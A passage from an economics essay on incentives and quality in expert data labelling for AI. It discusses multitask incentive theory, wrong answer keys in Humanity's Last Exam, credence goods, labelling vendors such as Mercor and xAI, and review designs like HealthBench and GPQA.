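| 0.01 | 4.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Total effort rises by a quarter, but the item becomes worthless, and the requester pays a bonus of 5 for it. Even a bonus of 0.01 would do nearly as much damage, because the expert was indifferent between the two parts, so any difference in pay determines which one gets the effort.

Holmström and Milgrom prove the general version for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on luck. In the single-task model, noise and risk aversion were the only reasons for weak incentives.

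### What softens the result

The collapse to zero depends on three strong assumptions, one of which is that the expert does some work willingly. If the cost of care were t²/2 instead, a fixed wage would produce no care, and the requester would get nothing with or without the bonus.

Another assumption is that the item is worthless without unmeasured care. Suppose professional pride stops the expert from ever putting less than 1 unit into soundness. With the bonus of 1, the expert then puts 4 units into the measured work and 1 into soundness, and the item's value stays at 2. The requester still gains nothing from the additional effort, which costs the expert 0.5.

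The remaining assumption is that the two kinds of care compete fully for the expert's attention. Let x and y be the amounts by which measured and unmeasured care exceed 2, and let the cost of care be

(x² + y²)/2 + k·x·y.

At k = 1, this is the same as the original cost. At k = 0, more care in one part doesn't make the other more tiring, and below 0 it makes the other easier. If there is no noise, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

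b = B₁ − k·B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the requester of slightly more measured and unmeasured care.

| How the two kinds of care interact | Best bonus | Measured and unmeasured care | Value minus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete fully (k = 1) | 0 | 2 and 2 | 2.00 |
| Compete partly (k = 0.5) | 0.18 | 2.24 and 1.88 | 2.03 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 0.45 | 2.45 and 2 | 2.11 |
| Help each other (k = −0.5) | 0.73 | 2.97 and 2.49 | 2.36 |

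Requiring annotators to cite a source for every claim could belong in the last row, since an annotator who looks for a source may discover that the claim is false. A bonus for speed probably belongs near the top.

The requester could also pay a second expert to score soundness. If care over format and care over soundness compete fully for the first expert's effort, both must earn the same bonus, or that expert will drop the one that earns less. Suppose risk aversion is 2, the requester measures format perfectly and the soundness score has a noise variance of σ². The best bonus for each part is then 0.5/(1 + 2σ²), which is 0.5 when the soundness score is exact, 0.125 at a variance of 1.5 and 0.02 at a variance of 10. Noise in the soundness score therefore lowers the best bonus for format too, even though format is measured perfectly.

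Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A clerk could earn a bonus for checking citations and formatting, while a cardiologist on a fixed wage judged the medical content. This would not help when the measurable and unmeasurable parts belong to the same act, such as how quickly and how well someone reads an answer.

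This argument is theoretical, and its supporting evidence comes from other trades. Holmström and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives based on sales or profit. They attribute the difference to the restaurant's value, which is hard to measure and which an employed manager with a sales bonus would neglect. Expert annotators may be more conscientious than restaurant managers, or they may have less contact with anyone who would notice neglect.

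### How Humanity's Last Exam could reward wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions for testing language models. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, the vendor from OpenAI's early projects, collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) sets out the rules.

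The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. But a question could go forward only if several leading models failed to answer it. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors also had to supply a detailed solution.

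The model check measured difficulty automatically and immediately, but checking whether the contributor's answer was correct took expert time. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 13,000 questions that passed the model check would take about 1,100 hours, and spending an hour on each would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. The limit is understandable, but it meant relying largely on contributors to get the answers to difficult questions right.

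A wrong answer key helps a question pass the model check, because a model that answers correctly disagrees with the key and appears to fail. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 5% of those attempts had wrong keys and that the models failed to match a wrong key 95% of the time.

| | Attempts | Passed the model check |
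|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 66,500 | 9,675 |
| Wrong key | 3,500 | 3,325 |
| Total | 70,000 | 13,000 |

In this example, wrong answer keys make up 5% of the attempts but 26% of the questions that pass, even though nobody has cheated. A contributor who makes an honest mistake sees every model disagree with the key and may take this as proof that the question is hard. Contributors who keep rewording a question until the models fail could also make it ambiguous by accident.

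The filter gets worse as models improve. If the models could answer 98% of the correctly keyed questions, only 1,330 of those would pass, alongside the same 3,325 with wrong keys. More than 70% of the questions that passed would then have wrong keys.

Reviewers reduced the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and experts selected the final set. The reviewers gave each question one to three reviews in the first round and would have caught some mistakes. But a reviewer who reads for five minutes can easily miss a wrong answer key that comes with a plausible solution.

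One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up language models in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept the draft's words if the same model played both roles. The answer key was "less than always", because different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to "always", which is what the theory implies. A model that knew the theory would have been marked wrong on the original question. An engineer could still defend the original key, since real chips do produce those differences, so the question's wording was arguably as much at fault as its answer.

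### The audit and the corrections

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

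An answer can conflict with the literature and still be right. The exam's rules allowed questions based on unpublished research, and a search of published papers would probably flag these questions. Such conflicts are worth knowing about even when the author is right, because an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for an exam.

The organisers responded with their own review and reported lower figures, which they described as rates of expert disagreement rather than error. They also offered rewards for reporting faults, carried out audits and announced an updated version called HLE-Rolling.

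In the most extensive review, Zhai and colleagues had outside experts examine each of the 2,500 questions and compared the answer keys with repeated attempts by several models. Experts at the researchers' employer, the Chinese technology company Alibaba, made the final decisions. When a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections.

| Review | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
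| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 confirmed, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

The 1,143 revisions overstate the number of wrong answer keys because they include questions in which only the written solution needed correcting. The models' scores give a better estimate. Scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by about 8 to 12 on the whole text-only exam. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must have made up roughly a quarter of the exam. In all five subjects that Zhai and colleagues analysed, the most common fault in the answers was that they were plainly incorrect.

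We would expect this pattern if the model check had favoured wrong keys. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, scored 33% on the original exam but only 14% on the questions that later needed a new wording or answer. After the corrections, it scored 52% on them. However, model answers helped reviewers find suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected keys may lean towards the answers models already give. Alibaba also develops Qwen, one of the models it tested. None of the reviews compared error rates before and after the model check, which would be a cleaner test of the filter.

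The errors affected the models' scores more than their rankings. All seven models in the published comparison kept their order after the corrections, except for two that had been tied. A requester using the faulty exam would have identified the same best model but underestimated how much the models could do.

### When experts honestly disagree

Phan and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 25% when they relied on a single reviewer, compared with 15.4% in their overall estimate. If both figures describe the same kind of question, about two fifths of the first reviewers' objections were not upheld on further review. Such objections could partly explain FutureHouse's higher figure, but so could a stricter standard or a closer search of the literature.

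We can use these figures to estimate how often a reviewer wrongly disputes a sound answer. If the 15.4% are all faulty and a single reviewer disputes every one of them, the reviewer must also dispute about 11% of the sound answers to reach 25% overall.

Mistaken reviews on this scale would only slightly weaken the incentive a bonus provides. Suppose contributors receive $100 if a single reviewer accepts their answer, and careful work raises the chance of a sound answer from 80% to 95%. Careful work would then earn them an extra $15 on average with a perfect reviewer, and about $13 with the reviewer in this example.

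The larger danger is that contributors learn which answers reviewers dispute. A specialist who knows that the standard textbook is out of date can earn the bonus more reliably by repeating the textbook than by correcting it. The requester would then lose the scarce knowledge it was paying for, while agreement rates rose. This is a conjecture, since the exam's reviewers recorded disagreement but not its effect on what contributors chose to write.

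GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry introduced by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, produced a similar level of disagreement. Other experts in the relevant field chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. About a quarter of the mismatches were therefore slips by the second expert. The rest could have come from faulty questions, real disputes or gaps in the second expert's knowledge, since two chemists with doctorates may know little about each other's specialisms.

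The kind of difficulty also varies by field. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not confirm at the first stage, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers mostly could not decide. Part of this difference comes from the project's scope, since Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in subjects where they expected that experts could settle the answer. A requester should still expect expert review to produce many firm corrections in some subjects and many unresolved cases in others.

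### Buyers who cannot judge the work afterwards

A requester that can't check labels when they arrive might hope to learn their quality later. Economists classify goods by when, if ever, the buyer can judge their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. With a credence good, such as a medical treatment or a car repair, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may never find out whether they got it.

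*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways sellers can exploit this. Each has a likely equivalent in expert labelling.

| Problem | Car repair | Expert labelling | Pay that encourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A cheap adjustment when the car needs a new engine | A quick opinion on a claim that needs a literature search | A fixed fee per item |
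| Overtreatment | A new engine when an adjustment would do | Two hours of research on an obvious error | Hourly pay, with proof of the hours |
| Overcharging | A bill for a new engine after an adjustment | A bill for two hours after a ten-minute judgement | Hourly pay, with no proof of the hours |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, which prevents overcharging, but a customer who can't tell whether the old part was faulty may still have paid for an unnecessary repair. Time-tracking software has the same limitation, because it can confirm that a lawyer spent two hours on a contract question but not whether the question needed them.

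Some evidence suggests that sellers exploit buyers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in health or in their attitude to surgery, so unnecessary treatment may not explain the whole gap. If the pattern carries over to labelling, a requester with one good chemist on staff could get better work from outside chemists, even if the staff chemist checks very little of it.

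Markets for credence goods can work well when three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, it must be efficient for the same expert to diagnose and treat, and either the buyer must be able to verify which service the expert provided or the expert must be liable for providing too little.

When buyers can verify the service, they can set fees that give the expert the same margin on each kind. If a quick judgement costs a specialist $20 in time and a thorough one costs $120, fees of $50 and $150 leave $30 either way. The specialist then has no financial reason to choose the wrong one. But the requester would have to know that the specialist had made a thorough judgement, which tracking software can't show.

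Liability is also hard to arrange. If a repaired car breaks down again, its owner can tell that the repair was inadequate, but a requester can't tell from a model trained on thousands of labels which of them were careless. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that every earlier study they review assumes either verification or liability. Those studies' favourable results don't apply to labelling that has neither.

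In a laboratory experiment, Dulleck and colleagues found that making sellers liable for inadequate treatment greatly improved outcomes, while letting buyers verify the treatment had at best a minor effect. The chance to build a reputation also made little difference. If this result carries over to labelling, a requester would gain more from agreeing to withhold payment for labels that later prove wrong than from recording how experts spend their time, though the requester would still need a way to find the wrong labels.

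The comparison with credence goods is incomplete because Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out cases where the expert puts unseen effort into the diagnosis, which is most of the work in labelling. They acknowledge the omission in a note and say they don't consider such cases less important. The mechanic in their model knows what the car needs and may lie about it, but a hurried annotator may not have worked out the right label.

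Not every expert label is a credence good. Outsiders found many of the exam's errors within about a year because the organisers had published the questions and answers. The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues could not settle are closer to pure credence goods. Outsiders cannot check labels that a company keeps private, so more of those labels may be credence goods in practice, even when an outsider could have identified the mistakes if they had seen the labels.

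### Reputation, professional norms and interest in the problem

Experts have reasons besides measured pay to work carefully. The exam's prize money averaged about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that passed the model check, which is little for graduate-level work. Contributors may have overestimated their chances of winning, but co-authorship or the challenge itself probably also attracted many of them.

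Holmström analysed reputation as an incentive in work first published in 1982. In that model, output depends on ability, effort and luck, and future employers use it to estimate how able someone is. If opinions about the person's ability have a variance of v, and luck has a variance of σ², employers give the latest output a weight of

v/(v + σ²).

An additional unit of effort raises employers' estimate of a worker's ability by this amount. If future pay rises one for one with that estimate, reputation acts like a bonus of the same size, although it isn't written into any contract. Employers expect the effort and allow for it, so they aren't fooled. But a worker who stopped making the effort would look less able than they are.

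With σ² = 1, the implied bonus is 0.5 for a new specialist (v = 1) and about 0.09 for a well-known professor whose ability is hardly in doubt (v = 0.1). So a requester that relies on reputation might get more care from people early in their careers, who may also have less of the knowledge it needs. The professor's reputation could matter in other ways, for instance if one embarrassing mistake would harm it more than many good answers would improve it.

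People gain reputation only from what others can see. The exam attached contributors' names and institutions to their questions for accountability, but a large share of the answers still needed correcting. One mistake among 2,500 questions may do little harm to a contributor's reputation, while an accepted question brings immediate credit. Co-authorship, like the prizes, depended on the models failing the question, so it could also reward wrong answer keys.

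Professional norms may keep experts careful in the parts of their work that nobody measures. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the Hippocratic Oath and its legal counterpart as the best-known safeguard against undertreatment. A doctor who would never skip a step with a patient may bring the same habit to labelling. But the doctor may also feel less responsible when comparing two chatbot answers than when treating a patient. The evidence on credence goods concerns patients and customers, so it doesn't show which response is more common among annotators.

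Holmström and Milgrom's model represents interest in the problem as the work a person does willingly on a fixed wage. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole described two ways bonuses could undermine such motives, apart from any crowding out by monitoring. In a 2003 paper, they argued that a worker offered a reward may infer that the task is unpleasant or that the employer doubts them. In 2006, they added that payment makes good behaviour a weaker sign of good character, because observers can't tell whether the person did it for the money. A mathematician who enjoys finding mistakes in proofs might enjoy it less, or get less credit for it, if paid $50 for each mistake. Both arguments are theoretical, and experts who depend on the income may welcome the payment.

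Commercial labelling often makes it hard for experts to build a reputation. Secrecy clauses and project code names make the work hard to describe to a future employer. If nobody outside the vendor can see the work, doing it carefully does not help an expert's career elsewhere. The vendor's own ratings could replace some of this incentive, but they rely on the same imperfect checks. An in-house expert whose manager understands the subject may keep more of it, and so may a freelance doctor who has advised the same team for years.

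Experts may also have mixed feelings about teaching a model to do their job. Some data workers in the union survey expected AI to replace them, but the survey didn't measure how carefully they labelled, so any effect on quality is a guess. Some experts might work harder because they want a medical or legal model to be safe. Those who wanted to withhold knowledge could leave out exceptions they had learned from experience and still meet every measured requirement.

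## Organising and reviewing expert labelling

Pay formulas can't make experts careful about the parts of their work that nobody measures, so AI developers depend heavily on recruitment and review. Most developers buy expert labels through outside companies that hire professionals as contractors. Elon Musk's xAI is an exception, with a large team of its own.

### Marketplaces, vendors and xAI's tutors

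Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched engineers overseas with technology companies, and moved into training data after AI developers asked it for professionals. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its 2025 valuation. It is also starting to sell evaluations and training data to ordinary companies that want their own AI agents.

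The fullest account of the work is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. *你可能會是下個目標* is a repost of it that circulates without an author's name.

| | Who does the work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 30,000 professionals a week in early 2026 | Independent contractors with no set hours |
| Surge AI | Supreme Court litigators and former consultants, among others, according to its advertising | Contractors on its platform, Data Annotation Tech |
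| Scale AI | More than 700,000 graduates, by its own count | Contractors, many of them on Outlier |
| xAI | Hundreds of experts in June 2026 | In-house tutors on a salary |

Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. If around 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is 0.6% of the network, so most members have probably signed up but are not currently working. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States.

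Advertised pay varies by a factor of 25. In late 2025, Mercor offered $16 an hour for tagging videos, while recruiters in October 2026 advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Annual income is hard to infer from these rates because projects stop and start. One playwright told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month, while a linguist had steady work for a year and then none for five months.

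Vendors can lose a major client suddenly, just as annotators can lose a project. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of a data breach. An expert who works only through Mercor can therefore lose work because of a security failure unrelated to labelling.

Working in-house has not guaranteed a long relationship either. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 generalist tutors by email on a Friday night, according to a Business Insider story relayed in Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reported that the layoffs cut the annotation team from 1,500 people to about 1,000. xAI responded by pointing to a post about its hiring, and planned to expand its specialist tutor team tenfold.

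In the first months of 2026, xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians to train its Grok chatbot. It then paused this hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 June. The pause was meant to be temporary and happened because the recruiting department was overloaded, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, a second-hand account of the same story. Within a week, an engineer from the satellite service Starlink had taken over the team, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

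The clearest advantage for xAI's tutors was notice. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reported that those who lost their jobs on 12 September were due their salaries until their contracts ended on 30 November. A contractor on a cancelled project doesn't get those eleven weeks' pay.

Marketplaces also combine working terms that don't belong together in Holmström and Milgrom's theory. Contractors normally give up job security in return for freedom, but Mercor closely controls its contractors without giving them an employee's security. By March 2026, workers had filed three class-action lawsuits accusing Mercor of misclassifying employees as contractors, and had brought similar cases against Surge and Scale.

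### One task from recruitment to delivery

Dzieza follows a content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour. This led to an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. Mercor's staff review such interviews. A few weeks later, the company offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software.

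Katya joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were already working. Each person wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. A task took several hours. Katya's finished work went to reviewers she didn't know, and then to a developer that managers called only "the client".

The developer trains or tests a model on a batch, and the project usually pauses while the developer looks at the results. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, such as organic chemistry instead of chemistry in general. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's quoted price is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time limit.

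| | What they usually see | What they usually don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The instructions, their own task and the time limit | The client, the purpose and the effect on the model |
| Reviewer | The prompt, the ideal answer and the criteria | What the expert considered and rejected |
| Vendor | Hours, review results and the client's instructions | The client's plans and most of its training results |
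| AI developer | The batch and how the model changes | Who wrote each item, and under what pressure |

The reviewer's row is partly an inference, since Dzieza mostly interviewed people who wrote or graded items. The developer can learn that a batch of chemistry questions failed to improve its model, and the vendor knows which chemists wrote them, but neither can connect the failure to one person's work unless they share records.

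Even a willing developer may take too long to pass on what it learns. Lambert warns that unless new data fits straight into the developer's training system, the vendor will wait a long time for the feedback it needs to improve collection. Developers also have to book scarce specialists, such as mathematicians and programmers, weeks ahead, so they can't pause until they understand the first results. In a six-week contract, experts might repeat the same mistake in most batches before anyone tells them.

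### Unnamed clients and sudden cancellations

Katya's first project paused two days after she started and ended a few days later. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler described a similar experience in a May 2026 WIRED essay originally titled *I Work in Hollywood*. One project was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week, but she got 10 hours a week for two weeks. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects, according to an extract published by Longreads (2026).

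Mercor told WIRED that it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change, and that contractors choose when and how much to work. Its spokesperson told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who had taken project work but expected a full-time job. These replies address the complaint about job insecurity better than the complaint about lack of information. A senior employee at another data company said of the AI developers, "They want to keep us in the dark", so vendors leave the experts uninformed too.

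Cancellations lower V, the value of keeping the job, so experts have less fear of losing it. Suppose a project pays an expert $20 an hour more than other work, and carelessness saves effort worth $20 an hour but has a 1% chance of being detected each hour. If projects last 170 hours on average, as Fowler's should have, V is $3,400 and the expected loss from carelessness is $34 an hour, more than the $20 it saves. If they last 20 hours, V is $400 and the expected loss is only $4 an hour.

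A marketplace could restore the incentive to work carefully by offering its most careful experts the next project. But managers often post only a link to other projects, for which thousands of people apply. Katya applied dozens of times and got three jobs. Unexplained dismissals weaken the incentive further, because workers can't tell whether more care would have kept them their jobs. Surge's workers sometimes log in to find that their tasks have disappeared, and one who had trained voice models never learned whether the quality of his work had slipped.

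Distance can also increase during a project. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. The new project had no team leads, no help channels and no way for workers to message one another. Comparing the accuracy of labels before and after the change would have been useful, but could not have separated the effects of lower pay, lost support and the departure of people who refused the new rate.

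None of these accounts measured label quality. They record changes in behaviour, such as the retail expert who started using chatbots when her time limit fell. Any further claim, such as that secrecy makes experts less careful, is an inference. Workers who speak to journalists may also be unhappier than most.

Knowing who the client is isn't enough to keep annotators content. The contractors who rate answers for Google know whose model they are improving, but ten of them told The Guardian in September 2025 that they had become disillusioned. They cited isolated work, tightening deadlines and doubts about the product's safety, according to passages quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

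Being fully open with experts about how much of their work goes unused could make them take less care. Chandler and Kapelner's workers did worse when they expected the researchers to discard their labels, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

### What the remedies restore

Requesters have tried or proposed several ways to improve expert labelling. Some make quality easier to measure, while others give experts reasons to be careful when nobody can measure it.

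| Remedy | How it could help | Main cost | Measurement or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grading criteria | Splits one large judgement into small ones that others can check | Expert time before any scoring starts | Mostly measurement |
| Layered review | Gives a second expert the chance to catch mistakes | Up to as much again per layer | Measurement, if reviewers are independent |
| Paid disagreement resolution | Separates slips from faulty items and real disputes | Expert time on disputed items | Both |
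| Long engagements | Makes the job worth keeping and builds a record | Pay during pauses | Both |
| Named credit | Puts the expert's reputation at stake | Less secrecy, perhaps higher wages | Mostly trust |
| Experts as co-designers | Corrects bad instructions early and gives experts a stake in the result | Meetings, and some loss of control | Mostly trust |

### Grading criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in May 2025 of how well language models handle health questions, is among the best-documented uses of grading criteria. OpenAI engaged 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten for each.

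Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, is used to check which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose an answer can earn 10 points for telling someone to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language, but loses 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that does all of these except ask about other symptoms scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 30%.

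Written criteria spread the cost of a physician's expertise over many answers. If a physician charges $150 for the hour it takes to write the criteria, and a developer uses them to score 1,000 answers, the physician's time costs 15 cents per answer. Checking is also easier, since a second physician can tell whether an answer mentions an ambulance much faster than they can judge whether it is good medicine.

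OpenAI drew up 34 criteria for especially important behaviour, such as referring emergencies promptly, and applied each one to a conversation only when several physicians agreed that it was relevant. This produced a stricter version of the test with 3,671 conversations. Most of the test's 48,562 criteria were specific to one conversation and did not need the same agreement.

OpenAI also compared GPT-4.1's decisions on those validated criteria with physicians' decisions. In five of the seven subject areas, the model agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did. This is good evidence that a model can apply clear criteria, but the comparison did not test whether the physicians chose the right ones.

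If each conversation has ten criteria, 5% of criteria are faulty, and the faults are independent, about 40% of conversations will contain at least one faulty criterion. A faulty criterion usually does less damage than a wrong answer key because the other nine criteria still count, but one worth 10 points could reverse the ranking of two answers.

Missing criteria are harder to find. A single list doesn't show how many it leaves out, but a requester could get a rough measure by asking two physicians to write lists separately for the same sample of conversations. If each lists eight criteria and six appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the full number as 8 × 8/6, or about 10.7. Each physician would then have found about 75% of them. The true share is probably lower, because both people tend to list the obvious criteria and miss the subtle ones.

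HealthBench also suggests that experts are becoming more useful as judges than as writers. Physicians who started from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models could improve on them, but those who started from answers by the April 2025 models could not, at least by HealthBench's own criteria. A developer might therefore learn little from paying doctors to write example answers, but still need them to decide what a good answer should contain.

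### Review and bonuses in GPQA

Multiple rounds of review work best when the reviewers don't miss the same mistakes. If one reviewer catches 70% of mistakes and a second independently catches 70% of the rest, 9% remain. But if the mistakes left after the first review are subtle and the second reviewer catches only 30% of them, 21% remain. Rädsch and colleagues found that vendors' reviewers barely improved the outlines of surgical instruments, so having more people check finished work may add more cost than quality.

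In GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, reviewers attempted the questions before they saw the answer key. An expert in the writer's field attempted each question and gave feedback, the writer revised the question, and a second expert attempted the new version. Three skilled non-experts, who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields, then tried it with full web access. The main set has 448 questions, and the strictest subset has 198.

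Question writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and the non-experts did not. For example, a writer might earn $20 for each of two experts who match the answer key and $15 for each of three non-experts who don't. The experts' attempts guarded against a problem that later affected Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong answer keys helped questions qualify.

| | Sound key | Wrong key |
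|---|---|---|
| Chance that each expert matches | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that each non-expert matches | 34% | 20% |
| Average bonus from non-experts | $29.70 | $36.00 |
| Average bonus from experts | $26.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | $55.70 | $40.00 |

The chances in the right-hand column are invented. If writers earned only the bonus from non-experts, they would gain $6.30 by supplying a wrong answer key. With both bonuses, they earn $15.70 more for a sound key than for a wrong one.

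Using non-experts to test whether questions are hard fails if they don't try, since careless attempts make every question look hard. GPQA's non-experts could earn a bonus for correct answers and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their incentive and time spent make it more plausible that the questions were hard, although it is difficult to distinguish people who searched diligently and failed from people who gave up early and left the page open.

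The design makes measurement possible again, but it is expensive. Each question takes the writer's time plus five attempts by highly educated people. GPQA estimates average pay at about $95 an hour, so at half an hour each, the three non-experts alone would cost more than $140 per question. The bonuses also don't depend on whether a question is worth asking, so a writer could earn the maximum with an obscure fact that any specialist remembers and nobody else can find.

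Requesters can shorten review by adding further checks only when experts disagree. At GPQA's rates, 100 questions attempted by one expert each would produce 35 disagreements. The requester could first show each dissenting expert the explanation, which would take ten minutes, and about nine would recognise a clear mistake of their own. A third expert would then spend an hour on each of the 26 remaining disputes. This would take about 32 hours, compared with 100 if a third expert answered every question.

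If requesters pay experts a bonus for winning a dispute, they encourage them to defend their mistakes, while a bonus for reaching agreement encourages experts to give in. Paying for the time spent, whatever the outcome, avoids both problems but relies on experts to concede honestly. OpenAI's researchers resolved most of their disagreements by discussion in 2020, but they were colleagues who all wanted good labels, and strangers on a marketplace might behave differently.

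### Long engagements, credit and co-design

Long engagements raise V and give a requester time to build a record of each expert's work, but the requester may have to pay for idle time. Guaranteeing a specialist five hours a week at $100 an hour during a six-week pause costs $3,000. If a replacement would need 30 hours of paid training at the same rate, the guarantee costs no more than letting the specialist go. The evidence that long engagements help is thin, because OpenAI's 2020 project changed too many other things at the same time to isolate their effect.

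Crediting experts by name costs little but conflicts with the secrecy that AI developers demand. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that this secrecy works like "pricing power" for the labs, because experts can't use their experience to ask for higher pay. If so, credit might raise wages as well as care. As a compromise, a vendor could issue a certificate that states an expert's field, hours and review record without naming the client. Humanity's Last Exam credited its contributors and still contained faulty answers, so credit is a poor substitute for checking.

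Involving experts in designing the labelling work could fix problems that incentives would not. Lawyers, designers and scientists on Mercor's projects complained of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers, one of whom answered a request for guidance with a picture of a corgi and the words "Use your judgment". An expert, such as a pharmacologist, who helped write the guidelines could have settled such questions in advance. But experts may choose criteria that suit their own school of thought or are easy for them to meet.

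Mercor's "world-building" projects are a 2026 example of giving experts more control. Teams of bankers, lawyers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and write a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks that a model fails, then writes the ideal answers and the grading criteria. Because the teams are separate, the second can notice the first's errors. But the experts still don't know who the client is, and some worked several 16-hour days. Dzieza gives no error rates for the finished tasks, so the account is better evidence of what vendors sell than of how well it works.

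### In-house experts or a marketplace: a worked choice

Suppose a developer needs pharmacologists to write grading criteria for 1,000 questions about drug interactions, and each set of criteria takes an hour to write. The developer can build a small in-house team or use a marketplace. Having another expert review a set also takes an hour. Reviewers find 70% of the faulty sets and correct them at no further cost. All these figures are assumptions.

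| | In-house team | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of recruiting and setting up | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per expert hour, including overheads or fees | $150 | $140 |
| Share of sets that a second expert reviews | 20% | 50% |
| Faulty sets before review | 8% | 15% |
| Cost of writing and reviewing, with set-up | $240,000 | $220,000 |
| Faulty sets left after review | 69 | 98 |

The in-house team costs $20,000 more and leaves about 29 fewer faulty sets, so it is the better choice if each remaining fault costs the developer more than about $700. That cost could include tracing the fault later, retraining a model, or releasing one based on a misleading test. The next table uses $1,000 per fault except where it lists another figure.

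| Change in the assumptions | In-house total | Marketplace total | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $308,800 | $317,500 | In-house, by $8,700 |
| Marketplace is 20% cheaper per hour | $308,800 | $275,500 | Marketplace, by $33,300 |
| Marketplace reviews 20% of sets | $308,800 | $307,000 | Marketplace, by $1,800 |
| Each fault costs $5,000 | $584,000 | $707,500 | In-house, by $123,500 |
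| Marketplace experts make 8% faulty sets | $308,800 | $272,000 | Marketplace, by $36,800 |
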